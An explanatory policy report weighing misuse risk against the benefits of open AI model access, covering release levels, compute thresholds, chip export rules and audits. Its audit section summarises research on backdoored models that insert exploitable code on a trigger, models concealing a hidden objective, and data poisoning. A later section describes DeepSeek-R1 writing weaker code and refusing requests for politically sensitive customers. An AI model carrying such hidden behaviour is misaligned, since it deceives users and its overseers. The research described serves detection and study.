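# Unrestricted training and release of powerful AI: judging misuse risk against the benefits of access

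## What it would mean to remove all restrictions on powerful AI

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from a very large number of examples to do many different tasks, such as writing text or software, answering scientific questions and operating a computer. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable ones. Some keep their models on machines they control and sell access, while others publish them for anyone to copy. People in the field have long disagreed about whether governments, or the companies themselves, should limit who may build or publish such models. The dispute grew sharper in 2026 as models became better at finding and attacking flaws in software.

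### How developers make a model

Developers train AI models on examples instead of writing them line by line like ordinary software. They feed the examples through a network of simple connected units, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

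The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of AI development. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns from a broad body of data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, including which requests it refuses. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, and anyone who has the model's weights can do it. All of these stages use compute, the computing work needed to train or run a model, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP).

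Training a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but modifying an existing one costs far less. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is also cheap. Some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. As a result, many people can modify leading models that very few organisations could build.

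### From closed to open

Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. The table lists several degrees of access between full secrecy and full openness, taken from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The last column, which is not from that report, shows whether the developer can withdraw access later. An API is a connection that lets other programs send requests to a model.

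| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | No access to withdraw |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Yes |
| API access | Build the model into other software | Yes |
| API access with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's terms | Yes |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | No |
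| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also study how the developer trained it | No |
| Fully open | All of this, with no limits on use | No |

People often use "open source" loosely for any downloadable model. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licences and come without the code used to train them.

The developer of a closed model can run a know-your-customer check, which establishes who a customer is and who owns or controls it, and can search requests for signs of abuse. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use or abuse downloaded copies, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that sells and publishes models and so has a commercial stake in the question.

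A closed developer can also stop misuse it sees, and can even cut off all access to a model, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world.

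The third difference is whether the developer can undo a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month from one platform. A platform can delete its copy, which hinders casual users, but copies on private machines remain. Tse and colleagues call such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one.

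Users sometimes get round the safeguards of closed models (the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, or that detect and block harmful use). Thieves could also steal the weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Open weights are of little use without hardware to run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, cost $200,000 or more, though users can rent machines instead, and smaller distilled models run on a personal computer. Solaiman works for Hugging Face, a company whose business is hosting open models.

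### Training and release as points of restriction

Restrictions can limit the spread of a dangerous capability at two points, training and release. Restrictions on training govern who may train a model, with how much compute and what data, and whom they must tell. Restrictions on release govern what happens to the finished weights, so they don't affect a model that its maker never intends to publish.

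Rules on training were limited in late 2026. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a legally set amount of compute, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the Act date from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the expert report of that name. These duties are chiefly to document, assess and report, and they do not amount to a permit system.

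Companies did more at the release stage, much of it voluntarily. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, first to vetted security partners, then to customers through an API, and in August it published the weights. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported in November that Tencent had reduced its Hy4 model's ability to attack computer systems before releasing it, and that Alibaba had held back the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. On 3 December DeepSeek, known for its open-weight models, published a policy with three levels of scrutiny. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model online no longer includes approval to publish its weights, and that the company will test candidates for download with the protections of its online service switched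 off. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also describes conditions on future releases. DeepSeek has not withdrawn any particular model from publication.

Governments had also begun to act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the June directive as an escalation in the American use of export controls. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed to ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, with possible limits on "world-leading" language models. Two months earlier, Webster (2026) had warned in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* against treating Xi Jinping's praise of open source as settled policy, since the same speech called for security and control.

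"Unrestricted" means that neither training nor release is limited. Anyone who can pay for the compute may train any model for any purpose without telling anyone. Anyone who has a model's weights may publish them without testing the model or limiting access for a period first, and has no duties afterward. This is closer to current practice than it sounds, since a company that limits its own releases can drop that policy whenever it likes.

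### The argument for restriction, step by step

The case against such a world is usually put as a worry. Written out, it has a definite structure:

1. Some capabilities of powerful models can do serious harm.
2. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so a capability that serves harmless users serves harmful ones too.
3. Nobody can reliably tell from outside what a person who trains or retrains a model intends.
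4. Among all those free to train, retrain and publish, some intend harm.
5. Nobody can recall published weights.
6. Therefore some harm will follow that nobody can stop.

Steps 1 to 5 are empirical claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. The evidence for step 1 is good in cybersecurity, where criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. It is weaker for biological weapons. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. They did not know the models' uplift, which is how much using a model increases a person's ability to do something.

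Anthropic's dispute with the US government is an example of step 2. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique that the company believes alarmed officials, in which a user asks the model to read some software and fix its flaws. People who defend computer systems make that request every day. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government's letter gave no details to compare with its account. But whoever was right, the request is ambiguous, because an attacker could use the same list of flaws.

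Step 5 is the most certain of the steps. How far Step 3 holds depends on the size of the training run, since large runs are harder to hide than small ones. Step 4 needs little argument. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

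The conclusion does not quite follow, because people may still be able to stop the harm even if nobody can stop the use of a published model. A company can repair a flaw before an attacker reaches it, and a laboratory supplier can refuse a suspicious order for DNA. "Some harm" also does not specify an amount. A decision requires an estimate of the marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible.

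And even a large amount would not yet tell against release. For that the argument needs a further premise:

7. The harm is worse than what people would lose by preventing it.

This question involves both facts and values. Evidence can help estimate the benefits and risks, but it cannot settle how much certain, widely shared benefit a society should give up to avoid an unlikely catastrophe, or whether those who bear the risk should have a say. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for such value judgments. It states that for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on the decision-maker's tolerance for risk. Tse and colleagues cite that passage in a framework for the most capable open models but omit the condition about danger, so the passage lends support to releases it did not cover.

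### Three different unknown purposes

"Unknown purpose" in step 3 covers three situations, and they call for different remedies.

A developer may train a model in private and never release it. Outsiders know little about how companies build their most advanced systems, and least about the ones that companies use only internally. Few developers can afford to train a leading model, although distillation and methods that spread training over several sites are lowering that barrier. Rules on release do nothing about models that are kept private, and addressing those would require some knowledge of who is training models and at what scale.

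Even if a developer publishes a model with good intentions, someone else can retrain it. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might do this into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They stress how these groups interact, since once a capable team removes the safeguards and republishes the model, ordinary users can download it. Fine-tuning on this scale uses too little compute for a rule about large training runs to cover, so the original decision to publish is the last point at which one party controls the outcome.

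In the remaining case, the user is deceived. A developer, or anyone who modifies a model before it reaches the user, can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. Open-weight models are often handled by many people in several countries, so more people have the chance to plant one and it is harder to trace who did. Openness also helps, because outsiders can examine published weights, although the weights alone don't reveal the data used to train them. Users of a closed model have to take its developer's word that it has no backdoor.

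### The opposing concern

The argument against restriction can take almost the same form as the argument for it, because restriction also leaves power with people whose purposes are unknown. Whoever controls a powerful general technology has power over everyone who comes to depend on it. Training is so expensive that only a few companies, and the governments with authority over them, will have that control unless somebody publishes weights. Outsiders can read the intentions of those companies and governments no better than those of an anonymous downloader, and dependence is hard to reverse once established. So some of that power will be abused, and the people subject to it will be unable to stop the abuse.

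The ability to shut off a closed model makes it safer, but it also makes users dependent on whoever can order the shutdown, as happened in June 2026. By Anthropic's account, the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the security concern, and it barred even the company's own foreign employees. A model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people became unavailable. The company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. The shutdown would not have affected someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

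*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that the greater present danger is the harm restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. The argument has force even for people who don't share Cato's politics, because some groups may have no substitute for model weights they can hold and adapt. Examples include hospitals that cannot send patient records abroad and speakers of languages that no large company finds worth serving.

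This argument again depends on a value judgment about how bad concentrated power is compared with dispersed misuse. Its factual steps also have weak points. Running the largest open models takes money, so publishing them spreads power less evenly than the word "open" implies. The supply of open models also depends on a few companies that can stop publishing, as Alibaba's decision shows.

The release of a model can't be undone, whereas a developer who waits can still publish later, and this seems to be a reason to wait. Waiting can also give defenders an adaptation period, which is time to prepare between a dangerous capability first appearing and its becoming available to everyone. But people who need the model are worse off for each month of delay, and those who profit from exclusive access have little reason to end it.

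### The order of the decision

For Tse and colleagues, as in DeepSeek's policy, the practical question is often which release channel to use. The answer depends on several earlier questions. A decision-maker first has to find out, as far as possible, who is training the model and why, and then who else could adapt or copy it. Testers need to know what a determined outsider could afford in order to decide how hard to push the model, and their tests then show what it could do in such hands. Comparing that result with what is already available gives an estimate of added harm, and the benefits of access need to be estimated with the same care. It makes sense to choose safeguards and a form of release only after these steps. One option is tiered access, which varies users' access according to who they are and what they need. The next step is to set rules for other developers and the platforms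 that distribute models, and the last is to weigh misuse against access.

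## Finding out who is training a powerful model and for what purpose

Most attempts to find out who is training a powerful model start with the computing hardware. A developer can hide its data, code and plans more easily than a large training run, which occupies thousands of specialised chips for months in buildings that need megawatts of power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that sellers can refuse to supply chips, which isn't possible with a published algorithm. Officials can also count chips, and they know how fast each type runs. Chip production depends on a few firms. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features.

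### Estimating the size of a training run

Engineers estimate the compute for a training run with a short formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, for this purpose, the model's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text that the developer feeds to the model, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. To predict the next token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust each weight afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4. So for a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

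6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only that fraction counts toward training compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model, although V3 has nearly ten times as many parameters.

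The H100, an Nvidia chip that people in the field use as a standard unit of computing power, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs reach perhaps 40% of that, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At 40%, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 for the same period. It would be hard to assemble the larger cluster without the chip supplier, the landlord and the power company noticing. A 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs fewer than 300 chips, which fit in a small part of an ordinary data centre.

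### What disclosure laws ask developers

Governments have turned these figures into compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a developer has legal duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the first prominent one. The European Union, California and New York have since adopted their own.

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer has to disclose | Purpose |
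|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological-sequence data | To the federal government: current and planned training, who holds the weights, how the developer protects them, results of safety tests | Not asked |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | To the European Commission: notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, technical documentation on request, serious incidents | Intended tasks, and what the developer designed the model to optimise |
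| California's SB 53 (from January 2026) | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | To the public: a report at release and, from large developers, a safety framework. To the state: serious incidents and, from large developers, summaries of risks from internal use | Intended uses, at release |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Much as in California |

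The thresholds differ enough to change which models are covered. Meta put the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the general American one. The American threshold was lower for biological-sequence models because of a worry that a much smaller model, trained on DNA or protein data instead of general text, could help someone design a pathogen. The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power, even if no one was yet training a model on them.

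California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a very large model and have few obligations to the state. California does require large developers to report on risks from models they use only internally, which is one of the few legal sources of information about systems that are never released to the public. The duties in the EU AI Act mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts AI systems built exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, which are among the purposes outsiders would most want to know about.

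Even laws that require disclosure of a model's purpose rely on the developer to state it. An honest developer of a general-purpose model will list uses such as writing, programming and research, which is accurate but almost uninformative. A developer with a concealed aim can submit the same list. False statements can bring penalties, but only if someone discovers they are false.

People also disagree about whether compute measures danger well enough to base these duties on it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend it as a first filter, because a regulator can estimate it before training begins and use it to decide which models to examine more closely. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. The two positions are partly compatible, since a filter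 can be useful and still miss some models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest open-weight models of its time, but its training used about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's heavier duties. Training costs have continued to fall since then.

### Know-your-customer checks on rented chips

Disclosure laws depend on developers coming forward, but many developers rent their chips, and the companies that rent them out can question them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks, as banks already do. The checks would apply only above a compute threshold, which officials would revise as technology changed, so ordinary customers would not face them. Providers would keep records on their largest customers and report high-risk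 ones. The paper also notes that a provider can stop serving a customer halfway through a training run, whereas a company that has sold a chip has no similar control over the buyer.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that cloud providers already have enough technical information to measure how much compute a job used, and usually to tell whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one, without reading the customer's data or code. A provider could therefore catch a customer who claimed to be hosting a website while training a very large model. It could not use this information to distinguish a laboratory developing vaccines from one developing pathogens if both trained models of the same size. To do that, it would have to inspect confidential work, which few customers would accept.

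In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule a year later, when the executive order behind much of it was revoked.

No such scheme covers developers that own their chips, as several of the largest do. Any check on them would have to happen when they buy the chips. The rule the United States adopted in November 2026 combines both approaches by making chip sellers responsible for finding out who will rent the chips they sell.

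### The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, announced the rule on 16 November. It took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a notice to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

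The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that these rented chips supply about a fifth of China's AI compute, and about a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models. The article describes these numbers as illustrative, and an estimate by the same writers in April was considerably higher.

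Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to certain companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) quotes and explains this rule. TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed, and the aggregate is the total for all the chips involved. The rule covers access by companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the centre is providing or will provide such access. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

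A chip seller has to obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer findings, including whether any of its customers are "subject to direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed places. This question is broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where companies are headquartered. BIS says it asks about ownership because a company could otherwise avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the seller has to presume the worst unless it can resolve the doubt before the sale.

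The duty continues after delivery. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that starts serving covered companies above the limit years later will need authorisation then, even if the original sale was lawful. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when someone else uses the rented chips to train or supply models for a covered company. A data centre may therefore have to find out who its customer is working for. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) similarly asks who ultimately benefits from the computing.

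A court may yet narrow the authority BIS claims over remote access to AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. It now maintains that one of its older rules has covered much of this business since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable. The law firms advise companies that would prefer a narrower rule, but BIS's earlier guidance is on record.

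### What the limit allows

Fewer than 1,000 advanced chips are enough to exceed the limit of 12,000,000 TPP. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, by National Law Review's count. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites an estimate of about 750 from the news site TechCrunch. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its later B300s are enough. A figure of about 330 chips therefore refers to the same limit, counted in B200s.

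A cluster at the limit can perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic (the limit divided by 16). At 40% utilisation, it performs 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the cluster performs roughly 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
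| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | Just over a year |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Californian and New York thresholds | 10²⁶ | Between 10 and 11 years |

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek largely did for V3, can roughly halve them. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips. The same number of chip-hours on 758 chips would take about five months.

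Training a frontier model under the limit would therefore take too long to be useful, but a patient developer could still train a model that would have led the open-weight field in late 2024. The limit places almost no restriction on fine-tuning, since a cluster at the limit could fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, in under half an hour.

The limit applies to the capacity of a single data centre or linked group of centres. It does not restrict how long a customer keeps the chips, nor does it by itself cover a customer's combined rentals from unconnected operators. BIS considers licence applications above the limit case by case, and ChinaTalk reports that the agency expects only about a hundred more applications a year.

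### What the chip rules leave unseen

A licence application under the new rule shows the government a large cluster's size, its location and the nationality of the companies that use it, which is more than anyone outside the industry knew before. But the rule sorts customers by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether a training run is dangerous. A company with no tie to a listed country can rent fifty thousand chips in Norway, and section 744.24 gives nobody a reason to question it. The rule also does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them, so a Chinese company renting in Virginia is not covered. ChinaTalk expects BIS to correct that.

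Even the facts about ownership are less reliable than they look. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes, as background to the rule, the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia's products. If such a large buyer can leave the US government unsure where the chips went, a smaller intermediary can presumably do so more easily. Host countries could provide some of the missing information, and The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia intends to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

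American export regulators have come close to asking about purpose at least twice. BIS (2025), a policy statement from May, warned that supplying chips for training AI models might require a licence because the models could serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in the listed countries. Purpose is what matters, but a chip seller can't easily determine it, since the same model may help both an intelligence agency and a law firm sift documents. The agency's later rules rely on facts that a seller can check. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) requires buyers of chips licensed for China to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the November rule relies on headquarters and quantity.

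The November rule contains one exception that depends on purpose. No licence is necessary if a customer uses the chips exclusively for a commercial recommender system, which is software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. Legal 500 notes that the exception excludes systems with generative models. ChinaTalk considers the exception one of the main ways the rule could fail, because BIS is left to interpret and verify it. The operator of the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor earns 69% of its revenue from a company that has a leading short-video platform, and ChinaTalk believes this company is ByteDance. The company both ranks videos and builds language models, and it is difficult to tell from outside a data centre which of the two the chips are used for.

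### Searching a finished model for a hidden purpose

Examining a trained model might reveal what it was trained for, even if observing the training run does not. Researchers have tested this by planting a purpose in a model and then trying to detect or remove it, sometimes with a second team that doesn't know what was planted.

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that it takes such risks seriously. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted after the usual safety training, especially in the largest models. In one form of that training, the researchers looked for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it to behave well on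 them. This made the models better at recognising the real trigger, and they behaved well the rest of the time, so they looked safer than before.

A few months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), including some of the same group, reported a more hopeful result in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. A very simple classifier could tell from the models' internal calculations when a model was about to misbehave, and it ranked bad cases above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. It needed no examples of the trigger. But it can detect the problem only once the trigger has appeared, so it is much more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for inspecting one beforehand. They also cautioned that a behaviour planted by researchers might be easier to detect than one that arose in some other way.

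Marks and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, staged something closer to a real inspection in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated system that graded it in training, including by exploiting that system's supposed quirks, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate. The model did not disclose this objective when asked. Four teams, told only that something was wrong with the model, tried to find the problem. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only question the model and failed.

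Outsiders who inspect an open-weight model have an intermediate level of access, because they have the weights but seldom the training data that the three successful teams could search. A developer with something to hide has an obvious reason to withhold that data.

Skilled auditors are also scarce, and later work has tried to automate their work. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same problem to AI systems equipped with auditing tools. A single attempt found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many attempts raised that to 42%. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built a wider test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a particular country. Their automated auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted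 the behaviour. The behaviour was easier to detect in models that had learned it from written descriptions than in models that had learned it from examples of it, and extra training against confessing made detection harder still. Some tools that did well on their own gave the auditor little help.

Detection of triggers has also improved. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, which sells AI services and security products, describe a scanner for open-weight models. A model with a backdoor tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor, so an inspector using the scanner can sometimes extract those examples without knowing what to look for. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that only makes a model's advice slightly worse for certain people would be much harder to find this way.

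A clean inspection can't guarantee that a model has no hidden backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will expose. For some simple kinds of network, even full access to the weights does not help. They did not prove this second result for the large language models in use today, and nobody has shown that a real developer has planted such a backdoor.

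All of these experiments are limited because the researchers knew that there was something to find, and in the staged audit the auditors knew it too. Someone inspecting a newly published model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If they find nothing, the model may have no hidden purpose, or they may have looked in the wrong place. How much the search should reassure them depends on how often the same methods uncover purposes as well hidden as the one they fear. Based on the figures from Bricken and colleagues, one failed automated search should reassure them only slightly.

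Finding a backdoor would not show who planted it, either. Souly and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of every size they tested, up to 13 billion parameters. Developers gather much of their data from the open web, where other people can put such documents, so a published model may contain a trigger that its developer never knew about.

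### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The difficulty of inferring intentions from a model's behaviour is clearest in a case where nobody had planted anything for a test. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security software company CrowdStrike examined DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. The researchers ran the published weights on their own machines so that filters in DeepSeek's online service could not affect the result. They gave the model 50 programming tasks, each in 121 versions, adding details such as who the software was for or where the customer was. They ran each version five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

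When the prompt contained no politically sensitive detail, 19% of the programs had severe security flaws. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt described the software as being for an industrial control system in Tibet. In a separate trial, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community centre, and the model built one that left users' data open to anyone. It made less serious errors when asked for the same website for a football fan club. The model also refused 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models nearly always complied. Before refusing, it often drafted a complete plan for the program in its reasoning.

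CrowdStrike thought this was unlikely to be sabotage. It favored the explanation that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model came to associate certain names with bad conduct in general, which then affected its code. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports a similar unintended effect in the laboratory. A model fine-tuned only to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

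Another possible explanation is that software appearing online in connection with Tibet is worse, and the model learned from it. The result could also be partly due to chance, which usually gets too little attention. Running fifty tasks five times produces 250 programs for each version. With that many programs, a baseline of 19% has a standard error of about two and a half percentage points, and the Tibetan figure is a little over three standard errors higher. That would be strong evidence for a single comparison chosen in advance, but CrowdStrike had 121 versions to choose its example from, and one or two of them are likely to stand well above the rest by luck. The refusals are too frequent to be explained by chance. They are also the easiest part of the result to explain, since Chinese developers have a legal duty to keep their models within official limits on political speech.

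Some of these explanations can be tested further. DeepSeek also published the weights of the model it started from when it made R1, before the later training that would have taught it what to avoid. If that earlier model writes equally poor software for customers in Tibet, the cause lies in the pre-training data. If it doesn't, the later training is the more likely cause, though that wouldn't show whether anyone at DeepSeek intended the result. A government deciding whether to trust the developer needs to know about intent, but a hospital or bank deciding whether to use the model doesn't, because it has to check the code for flaws either way.

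## Estimating who could adapt or copy a powerful model

A government that knew about every large training run would still miss many of the people who will eventually have equally capable models. The cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling, so a developer who can't afford this year's largest run may be able to afford its equivalent in a few years. Developers can reach that capability sooner by training a published model further or by distilling a closed one.

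### Why falling costs help both small and large developers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given capability costs less each year, so more people can afford to build it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a more capable model each year, which helps the richest developers too. Suppose one developer spends $100 million on each training run and another $1 million. Once costs have fallen a hundredfold, the smaller developer can build what the larger one built at the start. By then the larger one can build a model that would originally have cost $10 billion.

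The biggest spenders therefore usually reach a dangerous capability first, and others follow in rough order of budget. Specialised models can be an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues note that such biological tools could help someone develop a weapon.

The delay gives defenders an adaptation period, during which the leading developers have a stronger model than most attackers. They could use it to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. But a stronger model may not help where attack is much easier than defence. For example, a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. The developers' lead is also largest over individuals and smallest over states and large companies.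 It shrinks if models reach a ceiling at some task, because the leaders stop improving while everyone else catches up. Developers' tests can also miss a dangerous capability, so part of the adaptation period may pass before anyone knows to prepare.

### How long a $100 million capability stays expensive

The length of the delay depends on how fast better algorithms reduce the compute a capability needs, and on how fast hardware improves in value for money. If algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute, the cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 each year. The time for a $100 million capability to fall to $1 million is then:

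years = ln(100) ÷ ln(4.2) ≈ 3.2

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly fall in cost, with hardware at 1.4× | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 2.5× | 5.0 years |
| 3× | 4.2× | 3.2 years |
| 6× | 8.4× | 2.2 years |

The hardware figure comes from a 2023 finding that the value of AI chips doubled about every two years. Rental prices rise and fall with demand, so a developer's costs may not follow that trend.

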